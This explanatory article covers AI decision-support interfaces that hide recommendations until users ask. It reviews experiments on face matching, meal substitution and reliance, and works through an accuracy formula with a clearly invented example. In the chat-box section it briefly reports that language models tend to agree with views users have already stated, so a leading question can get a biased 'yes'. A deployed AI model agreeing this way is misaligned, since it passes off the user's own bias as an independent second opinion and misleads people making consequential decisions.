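# Showing AI advice only when the user requests it

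## What it means to show AI advice only on request

A decision support system is a computer tool that gives its user a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use such tools for diagnosis, and lenders use them to judge credit risk. The simplest design shows the recommendation alongside the case. An on-request display hides the AI's recommendation until the user asks for it by pressing a key, clicking a button or typing a question.

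A face-matching experiment shows the design in its simplest form. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people online to judge whether pairs of greyscale photographs showed the same man, much as border guards compare a passport photo with a traveller's face. A face-recognition model had already judged every pair and was right on 92.5% of them. In half of the blocks, the model's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" appeared with the faces. In the other half, participants saw only the faces unless they pressed a key to see the verdict. The faces stayed on the screen in both conditions, and participants could answer at any moment, whether or not they had seen the verdict. They knew that the model could err but not how often, and they got no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

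The model makes a prediction for every pair, but Kokje and colleagues call it advice only when a participant presses a key to see it. A prediction that the participant doesn't ask to see can neither help nor mislead them.

### Five displays, and who controls the timing

Researchers have built several displays that hold back AI advice, and they use different names for them. The designs differ in which event makes the advice appear.

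| Display | When the recommendation appears | Who controls the timing | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | Together with the case | The designer | Concurrent |
| On-request | When the user asks, if ever | The user | On-demand |
| After a first answer | Once the user has given an answer, on every case | The designer sets the rule, and the user's answer triggers it | Sequential, update |
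| Disagreement-only | After a first answer that differs from the AI's | The system, by comparing the two answers | Conditional |
| Fixed delay | After a set interval | The designer, by the clock | Time-delayed, wait |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes three ways of showing AI advice for the same task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In the on-request version, they could click a button labelled "See AI's suggestion". In another version, they gave a first answer, then saw the suggestion and could revise. In the fixed-delay version, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The AI was simulated, so the delay was not technically necessary.

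The disagreement-only display comes from a later experiment by Kokje and colleagues, again with faces. Participants first judged each pair unaided, then saw the model's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They knew this rule in advance, so when no verdict appeared, they could tell that the model agreed. This display doesn't correct mistakes that the person and the model both make.

There is some disagreement about how to classify the on-request display. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review of the psychology of working with AI advice, treat it as a variation on showing advice after a first answer, because both encourage people to judge for themselves first. That reason describes the aim of the on-request design better than it describes how the design works. A display that takes a first answer makes the user commit to one and records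 it. The on-request display in the face experiment recorded only one answer per pair, at the end, so when participants pressed the key for advice, there was no way to know what they would have answered without it.

The label "on-demand" can also mislead, because some studies hide something other than the recommendation. In a second face experiment, Kokje and colleagues kept "match" or "mismatch" on the screen throughout, and participants pressed a key to see only a similarity rating, given as a percentage. Participants had already seen the AI's answer before deciding whether to ask for anything, so the results are little evidence about hiding the recommendation itself. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the button brought up the suggestion and its explanation together.

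### Two ways of relying badly

People who work with an AI usually do better than people alone, but Buçinca and colleagues note that the pair usually does worse than the AI alone. The common explanation is overreliance, which means following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong. For example, a participant who would have noticed unaided that two photographs show different men might answer "match" because the AI did. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, notes that researchers often attribute overreliance to automation bias, the assumption that a machine must be right because it is a machine.

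Underreliance is the opposite failure, a wrong answer on a case where the AI's recommendation was right. Miller has in mind a person who sees a correct recommendation and rejects it out of unwarranted distrust. With an on-request display, a participant who feels sure can also get the pair wrong without ever pressing the key to see the correct recommendation. Kokje and colleagues count both as underreliance, and a designer should too, since the traveller at the border is no better off if the officer never saw the recommendation. With an always-on display, only the first can happen, at least in principle.

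People can agree with a wrong AI without relying on it. In the disagreement-only experiment, participants' unaided first answers already matched the AI's on about a quarter of the cases where its recommendation was wrong, whether or not they saw it. Counting such cases as overreliance makes the total too high for a display that hides advice.

### Why hide the advice at all

The most common argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of an initial reference point to bias later judgements towards it. If "match" is on the screen before the user has looked properly at the faces, the user may look for resemblances and overlook differences. Miller describes a similar effect, fixation, in which a person gathers evidence for one hypothesis and neglects the others. He adds that unrequested recommendations take control away from the person deciding. His remedy goes further than hiding advice until the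 user requests it. The tool would offer evidence for and against whatever options the person proposes, and would not necessarily recommend anything.

Some evidence from face matching supports the worry. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier work by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants were influenced by an algorithm's judgements even when told to ignore them. If people cannot disregard advice they have seen, it makes sense to try keeping it off the screen. It is less clear whether a first look without advice leads to better decisions. Steyvers and Kumar report mixed results from studies of advice given after a first answer. Some found that people were more accurate than they are unaided, while others found no difference in overall performance. The on-request display also protects against anchoring only for as long as the user thinks before asking, so it gives little protection to someone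 who asks at once.

A different argument is that people resist advice they did not ask for. Psychologists call this reactance. People who feel that their freedom to choose is threatened try to regain it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were told. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), a consumer study, showed students the taste scores and calorie counts of four granola bars, two of them clearly better than the others. The students then read a recommendation and said how many of each bar they would take, for a total of three. When a health magazine recommended one of the good bars, students took 2.12 of it on average. When the magazine recommended against the same bar, they took 2.71. The same advice from a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test made no significant difference, so the backlash was against expert advice.

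Two of the follow-up experiments make reactance a more convincing explanation than surprise or extra attention. In one, some students believed that they might receive the bar they chose, and others believed that the bar would be picked at random. After advice against the good bar, 95% of those with a real choice picked it, compared with 44% of those without one. In the other, a car magazine gave advice about a car. Among students who scored high on a questionnaire measuring how readily they react against restrictions, 92% chose the car when the magazine advised against it, and only 47% chose it when the magazine recommended it. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) ran a web experiment on interpersonal advice with 955 people and found that the process reactance theory describes fitted the data better than the alternatives.

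This is good evidence that unwanted advice can backfire, but it applies only loosely to the on-request display. None of the four experiments had a group that asked for the recommendation, so they cannot show that asking removes the resistance. The advice also arrived after the students had formed a preference, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann say it is unclear whether the effect would appear if advice came before the options or together with them, as it does in an always-on display. The granola experiments are much more like the disagreement-only display, where a person commits to an answer and then, without asking, is told that an expert system recommends a different one. Taken at face value, the study is a stronger warning against that design than against always showing the advice.

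Resistance and anchoring also have opposite effects. Anchoring makes users follow the AI too readily, which is harmful when the AI is wrong, while resistance makes them reject its advice, which is harmful when the AI is right. Both can occur, in different people or on different cases. But a designer who hides advice to reduce overreliance cannot also count lower resistance as a benefit, because less resistant users would follow more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

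The remaining reason concerns attention. Buçinca and colleagues expected people who had explicitly requested a suggestion to engage with the explanation that came with it. This is plausible, since a person who asks presumably has a question in mind. It is equally plausible that people ask mainly when they are lost, and so may be less able to notice a wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because their participants followed the model's verdict more often when they had asked for it.

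### A light form of cognitive forcing

The attention argument is part of a broader idea, the cognitive forcing function, which Buçinca and colleagues borrowed from medicine. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of the decision procedure that interrupts quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision and makes the person think the case through. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs, and a rule that a doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis before settling on the one that first came to mind. Training doctors beforehand to recognise their biases does not count, because it does not interrupt their reasoning when they make the decision.

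The case for applying this to AI advice depends on a claim about how people treat recommendations. According to dual-process theory, most everyday judgement is fast and relies on rules of thumb, while slow, effortful analysis is the exception. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of whether the AI is any good and act on it case after case, seldom weighing each suggestion on its merits. If so, adding explanations will do little, because users do not work through them, and the interface has to prompt them to think.

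Showing advice only on request is a weak way to make users think for themselves first, and Buçinca and colleagues called it "a light form of cognitive forcing function". Their other two designs withhold the suggestion for 30 seconds or until the user has recorded an answer. With the on-request design, users can click the button before looking at the meal, and those who do so every time are in effect using an always-on display with an extra click. Users can also skip the advice and answer on impulse. The design changes the default from advice that takes effort to ignore to advice that takes a small effort to get. Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance for the three forcing designs taken together but no significant differences among them, so their experiment could not show how much that change achieves by itself.

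Steyvers and Kumar point out that to ask for advice at the right moments, a user has to assess the AI's expertise relative to their own on the case at hand, before seeing its advice. With an always-on display, the user also has to judge when to trust the AI, but can at least compare its answer with their own.

A designer who is thinking of showing advice only when the user presses a key has four questions to answer. The first is how often people will ask. If they almost always ask, hiding the advice changes little, and if they almost never ask, the AI has little effect. The second is which cases they will ask about. A request is useful when it concerns a pair of faces the person would otherwise get wrong, but someone who is confidently mistaken has no reason to press the key. The third is whether people will check the advice against the faces or simply accept it. The fourth is how the arrangement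 affects the time taken, since deciding whether to ask adds a step to every case, but a user who does not ask has no advice to read.

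## Working out what hiding the advice can gain or lose

A designer can estimate how hiding the advice will affect accuracy before building anything. The calculation is easiest for a task with two possible answers, such as "match" and "mismatch", because anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation must then give the right answer. The designer can predict accuracy by adding up how often people will reach the correct answer in each possible way.

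### Counting the ways to be right

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out in general how following advice affects accuracy when the advice is always shown. A person gets a case right by following a right recommendation or overriding a wrong one. In their example, the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the person follows seven recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. The same overall follow rate can produce very different accuracies, so the calculation needs two follow rates, one for cases where the AI is right (right-AI cases) and one for cases where it is wrong (wrong-AI cases).

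An on-request display divides each group again, into cases where the user asks for the advice and cases where they don't. The calculation then has four kinds of input:

- AI accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases on which the AI's recommendation is right.
- The request rate, *q*, is the share of cases on which the user asks.
- The follow rate, *f*, is the share of cases with advice seen on which the final answer matches it.
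- Unaided accuracy, *h*, is how often the user is right on the cases they did not ask about.

The last three can differ depending on whether the AI is right, so each has a subscript, 1 when the AI is right and 2 when it is wrong.

Accuracy on request = a[q₁f₁ + (1 − q₁)h₁] + (1 − a)[q₂(1 − f₂) + (1 − q₂)h₂]

The first bracket covers cases where the AI is right, so a user who asks is correct if they follow the advice. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong, so a user who asks is correct only if they reject it. In both, a user who does not ask is correct as often as they would be without the AI. If the advice is always shown, both request rates are 1 and the formula simplifies to af₁ + (1 − a)(1 − f₂), though the follow rates usually differ from those when advice is shown only on request.

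Test data give the AI's accuracy, and a small pilot can measure unaided accuracy and the follow rates when advice is always shown. The request rates and the follow rates after a request are guesses until there is a prototype, so it makes sense to try a range of values for them.

A pilot without AI measures unaided accuracy over all cases, but *h* covers only the cases that users would not have asked about. The two are equal if people ask at random, and *h* is higher if they ask about the cases they find hard. Using one figure for both right-AI and wrong-AI cases is also a mistake. Steyvers and Kumar point out that the errors of real AI systems are correlated with human errors, which experiments with simulated AI often leave out. The face-matching data collected by Kokje and colleagues fit this pattern. In the disagreement-only experiment, people's first answers were wrong on about a quarter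 of the pairs the model got wrong, but on only 11% of the pairs it got right.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases. When its advice is always shown, users follow it in 95% of the cases where it is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong. When its advice is shown only on request, users ask for it in 30% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. They then follow right advice 97% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. When they don't ask, they answer correctly in 85% of the cases where the AI is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong.

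| Out of 100 cases | Always-on | On-request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 80 right-AI cases | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Correct answers on the 20 wrong-AI cases | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Correct answers in total | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| Agreement with the AI when it is wrong | 70% | 52% |

Hiding the advice until users request it lowers their agreement with the AI on wrong-AI cases from 70% to 52%, as the designer hoped, but overall accuracy still falls by 1.5 points. Accuracy on right-AI cases falls by only 6.4 points, but there are four times as many of them. Per 100 cases, users therefore lose 5.1 correct answers when the AI is right and gain 3.6 when it is wrong. A study that reported only the drop in agreement on wrong-AI cases would make the display look successful.

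Showing people more AI advice can make them more accurate overall even if they also agree with wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car asking prices were reasonable or too high. The AI's advice was always shown and was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group agreed with wrong advice more often (about 65% of the time, against 56%), but it was more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%) because it also agreed with right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%). The increase in agreement with wrong advice could be chance, since the experiment's four groups did not differ detectably when the AI was wrong. The difference when the AI was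 right was much clearer.

Adherence and accuracy can also fall together in real data. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was right 57% of the time. When explanations highlighted gendered features, adherence fell from 59.6% to 56.5%, which is closer to the AI's accuracy, yet the share of correct decisions fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. Similarly, in an image-classification experiment, they found that asking people to answer before seeing the advice reduced both adherence and accuracy.

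### Agreement is not the same as reliance

In the invented example, users of the on-request display agree with the AI on 52% of the cases where it is wrong. On 24% of these cases (30% asked, times 80% followed), users see the wrong recommendation and give the same answer. On another 28% (70% not asked, times 40% wrong unaided), they make the same error without seeing the recommendation, so their agreement does not come from relying on the AI.

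Researchers separate reliance on advice from agreement with it by looking at what people would have answered alone. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), an analysis of students' conversations with ChatGPT, distinguishes the "agreement percentage", how often a decision matches the AI's advice, from the "switch percentage", how often people change a first answer to match it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the human's, so reliance is undefined when the two answers are the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule to individual cases, counting overreliance only when someone gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice.

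By that standard, even the 24 points overstate reliance, because some of the users who saw the wrong advice would have made the same error without it. Suppose they would have been wrong unaided on 40% of those cases too. Then the advice caused only 12 of the 24 points. On the same assumption, the always-on figure of 70% contains 40 points of unaided error and 30 points that the advice caused. So hiding the advice cuts agreement with the wrong AI by about a quarter, from 70% to 52%, but cuts the errors caused by the advice by more than half, from 30 points to 12. Both descriptions are accurate, so two papers could report very different effects for the same display.

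Kokje and colleagues found this split in an experiment with the disagreement-only display, which records a first answer, so the two parts can be measured separately. Participants accepted wrong advice on 0.9% of all trials, compared with 2.12% when the advice was always on screen. But on another 1.92% of trials, their first answer already matched the AI's wrong verdict. In total, they agreed with the wrong AI on 2.82% of trials, more than with the always-on display, even though they accepted wrong advice less than half as often.

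Advice causes some errors, and the rest are ones that the person and the AI share. The distinction makes no difference to final accuracy, but it matters for deciding what to fix. Hiding more advice, or making users more sceptical of it, can reduce only the errors that advice causes. Reducing the shared errors requires a better AI, a better-trained user or a second opinion from another source.

### The accuracy at which hiding starts to pay

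Whether hiding the advice helps depends on the loss on right-AI cases, the gain on wrong-AI cases, and how common each kind of case is. In the invented example, accuracy on right-AI cases falls from 95% to 88.6%, a loss *L* of 0.064. On wrong-AI cases it rises from 30% to 48%, a gain *G* of 0.18. Hiding the advice raises overall accuracy when

(1 − a)G > aL, which is the same as a < G / (G + L).

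With these rates the threshold is 0.18 / 0.244, or about 0.74, so hiding the advice helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. If the AI were right on 70% of cases, accuracy would be 76.4% with the on-request display and 75.5% with the always-on one. If the AI were right on 90%, the on-request display would be four percentage points less accurate.

Hiding the advice must gain a/(1 − a) points on cases where the AI is wrong to make up for each point lost on cases where it is right. That ratio is four to one for an AI that is right 80% of the time, and more than twelve to one for the face-matching model, which was right on 92.5% of pairs. Mishra and colleagues draw the same trade-off as lines of equal accuracy, with a ratio of three to one for an AI that is right 75% of the time. The display therefore has to be more selective when the AI is more accurate.

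If a display makes people follow the AI less often, by the same number of percentage points whether the AI is right or wrong, its break-even is an AI accuracy of 50%. It therefore lowers people's accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result, that expected accuracy rises linearly with adherence when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

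The break-even leaves out a third design, which is to show no advice at all. Suppose again that the cases people ask about are no harder for them than the rest. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, people working alone would then score 77.5%, better than with either display. With these rates, the on-request display is not the best of the three at any level of AI accuracy, because asking at random mixes the results of having the AI with those of not having it. Always showing the advice is better when the AI is good, and showing none is better when the AI is poor. The on-request display can be the best only if people ask about the right cases. If they would have been right unaided on only half the cases they ask about, people alone would score about 69%, and the on-request display would be best at 76.4%.

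The 74% figure also assumes that people would behave the same with a better or worse AI, but they probably wouldn't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. A designer who swaps in a new model should re-estimate both the rates and the AI's accuracy.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input of the invented example at a time and keeps the others fixed. The last column gives the value that input would need for the on-request display to match the always-on display's 82%.

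| Input | Value in the example | Change in accuracy from one more point | Value needed to reach 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy, AI right (h₁) | 85% | +0.56 | 88% |
| Follow rate after asking, AI right (f₁) | 97% | +0.24 | Out of reach |
| Unaided accuracy, AI wrong (h₂) | 60% | +0.14 | 71% |
| Request rate, AI right (q₁) | 30% | +0.10 | 46% |
| Request rate, AI wrong (q₂) | 30% | −0.08 | 11% |
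| Follow rate after asking, AI wrong (f₂) | 80% | −0.06 | 55% |

Users' unaided accuracy on cases where the AI is right matters most by a wide margin, because it applies to the largest group. Of every 100 cases, there are 56 where the AI is right and the user does not ask for advice. There are only six where the AI is wrong and the user does ask, so overreliance after a request has the least effect, though it is perhaps the most obvious worry. Raising unaided accuracy by three points on cases where the AI is right would close the same gap as cutting the rate at which users follow wrong advice from 80% to 55%.

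The predicted accuracy of the always-on display is even more sensitive. If its users followed correct advice 93% of the time instead of 95%, its accuracy would fall to 80.4%, and the two displays would be level. A small pilot can easily be off by two points, so a predicted difference of one or two points in either direction should count as a tie.

Getting people to ask more often raises accuracy only slightly. With the same follow rates and unaided accuracies, raising both request rates from 30% to 100% would lift accuracy from 80.5% to 81.6%, still below the always-on display, and lowering them to zero would reduce it to 80%. To gain more, users would need to ask more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong, but they can't do this directly because they don't know which cases are which and can only ask when they doubt their own answer.

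Changing one input at a time is also a little artificial, because request rates and unaided accuracy change together. If people start asking for advice on their hardest cases, accuracy on the remaining unaided cases goes up. A designer who raises *q* in the formula should therefore consider raising *h* too, unless there is reason to think that people ask at random.

### What the formula leaves out

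The formula must change for tasks with many possible answers. In the meal experiment, a participant who rejected a bad substitute could still choose another bad one, so rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees a correct answer. The measured share of correct answers among cases where the user asked and the AI was wrong must then replace the term (1 − f₂). Someone who errs unaided may also pick a different wrong answer from the AI's, so the 28 points of shared error in the example would shrink even if people were no more accurate. For the same reason, Schoeffer and colleagues note that with more than two answers, their framework cannot determine from overall figures how much adherence and overriding was correct.

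The formula also requires an answer to every case. But a border officer who is unsure might send the traveller for a second check, and a doctor might order another test. If people can leave cases undecided, accuracy on the rest may rise only because the hard cases are no longer counted. The two displays may also differ in how often people leave cases undecided, since someone who is unsure might ask the AI under one design and refer the case under the other. A fair calculation would treat undecided cases as a third outcome, with a penalty that depends on the setting.

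The rates will probably change as people gain experience, but there is little evidence on how. Steyvers and Kumar observe that most studies cover a single session and so cannot track long-term changes in reliance. They also note that, without feedback on whether an AI was right, people judge it by checking its answers on cases where they are confident of their own. A user who asks only when unsure seldom sees the AI's answers on such cases, and so may be slower to learn how good it is. But that user also gets more practice at deciding alone, which could raise unaided accuracy, the input with the most influence in the example. The formula treats its inputs as fixed, so a forecast based on first-week behaviour may not hold for a tool that people use every day for a year.

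## Designing the request

The request rate and the follow rates are inputs to the accuracy formula, but they depend heavily on the interface. A designer chooses what to hide, when the user may request it, how much effort a request takes, what the system shows in response, and what it records. Experiments have tested some of these choices more than others. Two experiments hid only the extra information around a recommendation, and their results seem to conflict.

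### What to hide

Hiding everything, including the recommendation, is the only option that protects the user from anchoring, but a user who is confidently wrong may never ask for advice.

A milder option always shows the recommendation and hides only the supporting material, such as a written explanation or a score, until the user asks for it. In *Teaming with AI*, a dissertation on how people use AI advice, Papenkordt (2025) gives three reasons for this design: automatic explanations can overload people, they can provoke reactance, and people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is good. Because the user always sees the AI's answer, nobody misses good advice by failing to ask, but the design does nothing to reduce anchoring on that answer.

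The interface can instead show how sure the AI is about the case and hide its answer until the user requests it. This would help with a problem Steyvers and Kumar raise, that users have to judge the AI's expertise on a case before seeing its advice. But in the face-matching task, a similarity score above 60% means "match", so showing the score reveals the verdict. To avoid this, a designer would need a number that means the same for both verdicts, such as the estimated chance that the verdict is right.

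### A test of hiding only the score

In the second face experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the verdict stayed on the screen and only the way the similarity score appeared varied. Each person judged 160 pairs. The score appeared automatically for half of the pairs and after a keypress for the other half. It was 1 minus the distance that the model had calculated between the two faces, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. Eighty people finished the experiment, and 77 remained after the researchers excluded two who failed attention checks and one who averaged less than a second per pair.

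Participants asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs, or about ten of the 80 where they could. They asked on 12.0% of pairs where the verdict was right and 19.9% where it was wrong. These rates mean the verdict was wrong on about 12% of the pairs they asked about and 7% of the pairs they didn't. A request was therefore a weak sign that the AI had made a mistake. A designer could use it to send a case for a second check, although almost nine in ten requests concerned correct verdicts, which were much more common.

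Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two conditions. But on pairs where participants requested the score, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. When the AI's verdict was right, their odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 30% lower than with the automatic score (95% confidence interval 7% to 47% lower). When the verdict was wrong, average accuracy was highest after a request, but there were only about 92 such cases and the difference could easily be due to chance.

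Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a score when they doubt the verdict, and that seeing the score does not persuade them. The first conclusion is convincing. The second is harder to establish because participants chose which pairs to ask about. The statistical model accounts for each pair's average difficulty and each person's average skill, but not for one person's doubts about a particular pair. Someone already leaning towards "mismatch" might have rejected a "match" verdict with or without the score. People had the same doubts in the automatic condition but could not show them by requesting a score, so the researchers could only average doubtful and confident answers together.

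The only randomised comparison is between the two whole conditions, and it showed no difference in accuracy. Kokje and colleagues claim in their abstract that showing scores on request reduced overreliance, which is more than these results support. Every block also included an attention check in which the AI labelled a man's face and a woman's face as a match, so everyone saw it make a few obvious errors. This may have made people more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

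### When asking goes with more reliance

In *Navigating Transparency*, Papenkordt (2024) hid a verbal explanation, rather than a score, until participants requested it. The 151 participants did ten object-classification tasks with an AI's recommendation. Papenkordt deliberately made the tasks hard and the fourth recommendation wrong, and paid participants for doing well. One group could request a verbal explanation of each recommendation. The other had the same option and also saw, from the start, a number for how certain the AI was.

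About half of each group never asked for an explanation in any of the ten tasks. Education, age and attitude towards AI all affected who asked. Perceived difficulty and the AI's certainty did too, but less than Papenkordt had expected. This weakens the case for showing a confidence number so that people know when to ask.

Those who did ask relied on the recommendations more, about as much as people who had received the explanations automatically in an earlier experiment with the same tasks. They also took longer to decide, but were not consistently better at spotting the AI's error. Kokje and colleagues summarise the study as showing that asking reduced underreliance on right advice without reducing overreliance on wrong advice. The finding about errors is fragile because it rests on one planted mistake and roughly 75 people who ever asked.

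People who asked for a score agreed with the AI less, and those who asked for an explanation agreed with it more. Both studies kept the recommendation visible, so hiding it cannot explain the difference.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that the content matters. A text gives reasons for the verdict, while a similarity score is only a number. The best evidence for this comes from Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025), who randomly assigned 441 people to different kinds of support on the same ten tasks. Verbal explanations raised reliance, including on wrong advice, while numerical certainty helped people notice errors. However, people who got both relied on the AI even more, so adding a number does not necessarily reduce reliance. The experiment showed the explanations automatically, so it tests the effect of their content but not the effect of requesting them.

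Task difficulty is another possible explanation. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people decisions ranging from easy to hard. Explanations reduced overreliance on the easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance on the hardest ones. Face matching was fairly easy for the people Kokje and colleagues tested. In the disagreement-only experiment, first answers were right on about 88% of pairs, so most people had a judgement of their own to compare with the AI's verdict. People working on Papenkordt's tasks had less to go on and would have found a fluent reason harder to resist.

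The studies also compare different things, which may matter as much as either explanation. Kokje and colleagues compared the pairs on which people asked with the rest, whereas Papenkordt's main result concerns the people who asked. If people who like AI both ask for more explanations and follow more advice, the askers would rely on it more even if the explanations did nothing. If people ask for a score when they already disbelieve the verdict, they would agree with it less even if the score did nothing. So neither study shows that asking changes what people do with advice.

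A team with a working prototype could test how the requested information affects people's answers by withholding it on a random fifth of requests. The system would reply that no score or explanation is available for this case. People who got this reply would, on average, have the same doubts as those who got the information, so any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the information.

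### When the user may ask

If users can request advice as soon as the case appears, someone in a hurry can get help quickly, but nothing requires users to look at the case first.

A designer can lock the advice button for the first few seconds, but the user may spend them waiting rather than thinking about the case. When a case has several parts, it is more promising to unlock the button after the user takes a particular action. For a loan application, the button could become active once the lender has opened the income statement and the credit history. Lenders may click through the documents just to reach the advice, but the designer could detect this from the log if the documents were open for only a moment.

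The strictest rule lets users request advice only after entering a first answer, which also gives the team a record of their unaided judgement. Users may then defend that answer because they have committed to it.

The disagreement-only experiment by Kokje and colleagues is the closest test of that risk. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched 43.6% of the time. The study's other figures imply that the AI was right in about 64% of these disagreements, so participants switched less often than they should have. But the same figures imply that they were selective, switching about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong.

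Requiring a first answer on every case is a lot to ask in a busy job, and someone who has just answered may see little reason to request advice. A compromise is to require a first answer on a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten. That is enough to estimate unaided accuracy without changing the rest of the work much.

### What asking costs

Most on-request displays require only a keypress, but even a little effort can change behaviour. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, rather than inevitably over-trusting machines. If so, a designer can influence that choice by making help easier or harder to get.

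For a task with two possible answers, it is possible to work out when asking is worth its cost. Suppose a user thinks they are right with probability *p*, believes the AI is right with probability *a*, and has no reason to think that the two make the same mistakes. If the AI agrees, nothing changes. If it disagrees, the user should switch only when *a* is greater than *p*. Seeing the advice therefore adds *a* − *p* to the chance of a right answer when *a* is greater than *p*, and nothing otherwise. If a right answer is worth *V* and asking costs *k*, it pays to ask when

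p < a − k/V.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and asking is free, the user should ask whenever they are less than 80% sure of their own answer. If a right answer earns ten cents and a request costs one cent, they should ask only when they are less than 70% sure. The fee removes requests made when the user is 70% to 80% sure, where the advice would have added least. A few seconds of effort has the same effect if the user values the time.

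One weakness is that *p* is only what the user believes, so no fee or discount will get someone who is confidently wrong to ask. People may also not weigh costs this carefully. Half of Papenkordt's participants never asked, although the tasks were hard and the explanations would have helped them. A fee would probably reduce requests further. It makes most sense when people ask too often, or when each reply costs the organisation money, as it does when a specialist has to write it.

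Making people wait for the reply is a less obvious way to discourage requests, and it can backfire. In an experiment by Lebedeva, Kornowicz, Lammert and Papenkordt, included in Papenkordt's dissertation, 116 students made nine estimates, such as the number of lentils in a glass, and then saw an AI's estimate after a short or a long delay. With the longer delay, they generally moved further towards the AI's figure, except in one of the three kinds of task. Papenkordt suggests that people read a slow reply as a sign of effort. Earlier work by Efendić and colleagues found that slow responses made people trust an algorithm's predictions less, so it isn't settled whether delays raise or lower trust. But a designer who adds a pause to discourage requests could end up with fewer requests and more trust in each reply, including the wrong ones. Locking the button before the request avoids this problem,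 because the user can see that the pause is a rule of the interface and not the AI at work.

### What comes back: a button or a chat box

A button returns the same recommendation to everyone who presses it on a given case, so the team can easily test it by checking every possible reply before anyone sees it. But the reply may not address the user's doubt. For example, a border officer may want to know whether the model is accurate on a ten-year-old photograph, and a reply of "match" does not answer that.

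With a chat box, users word the question themselves. Putting a doubt into words might make them think harder about the case, which is what designers hope an on-request display will do. But it takes more effort than pressing a key, so people may ask less often. The wording also affects the reply. Language models tend to agree with views the user has already stated, so an officer who types "these look like the same man, don't they?" may get a "yes" based more on the wording than on the faces. An officer who asks about the same pair neutrally could get a different answer. A leading question can therefore produce advice that repeats some of the user's own bias as if it were a second opinion.

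Chat also makes it less clear what counts as a request. Someone may ask how to read a bank statement and also receive an opinion on whether to grant the loan. To hide the recommendation until the user wants it, the designer has to instruct the chatbot not to offer one unprompted, and then check that it follows the instruction.

Research on explanations that people can question is mixed. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites evidence that interactive explanations can improve people's understanding, but can also take more time and leave users less satisfied. It also cites findings that explanations adapted to the user do not consistently beat fixed ones. Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025) built IXAII, a system that offers explanations from four different methods and lets users choose their content and format. The experts and lay users they interviewed found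 it helpful for transparency, but interviews can't show whether having the choice improves people's decisions. Papenkordt's results suggest that people can follow explanations more without catching more errors. Papenkordt also worries that the fluent justifications of language models may discourage scrutiny.

A short menu of fixed questions, such as "What is the recommendation?", "How sure is the system?" and "What points the other way?", falls between the two extremes. It lets users pursue a specific doubt without their wording swaying the answer. A team that also wants free conversation could open the chat only after the fixed recommendation has appeared, and keep that recommendation on the screen. Users could then at least see if the chatbot changed its recommendation when they pushed back.

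Designers also often attach a warning to the reply. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered first, then saw a language model's advice, either alone or with one of three interventions meant to improve their reliance on it, and answered again. The interventions could cut overreliance significantly, but they generally cut useful reliance too. People's confidence also rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice, so a user's satisfaction with a reply is a poor guide to whether it helped.

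### Letting the assistant speak first

An assistant that offers advice unprompted can reach users who are confidently wrong and never ask, but it interrupts people and brings back anchoring and resistance.

Showing advice only when the AI disagrees with the user is a simple way to offer it unrequested, but the user must give a first answer on every case. Papenkordt proposes a different trigger for explanations, showing them automatically when the AI is very uncertain or the stakes are high. This trigger suits explanations better than recommendations, because a recommendation is least worth showing unrequested when the AI is very uncertain, which is also when a warning about the uncertainty is most useful.

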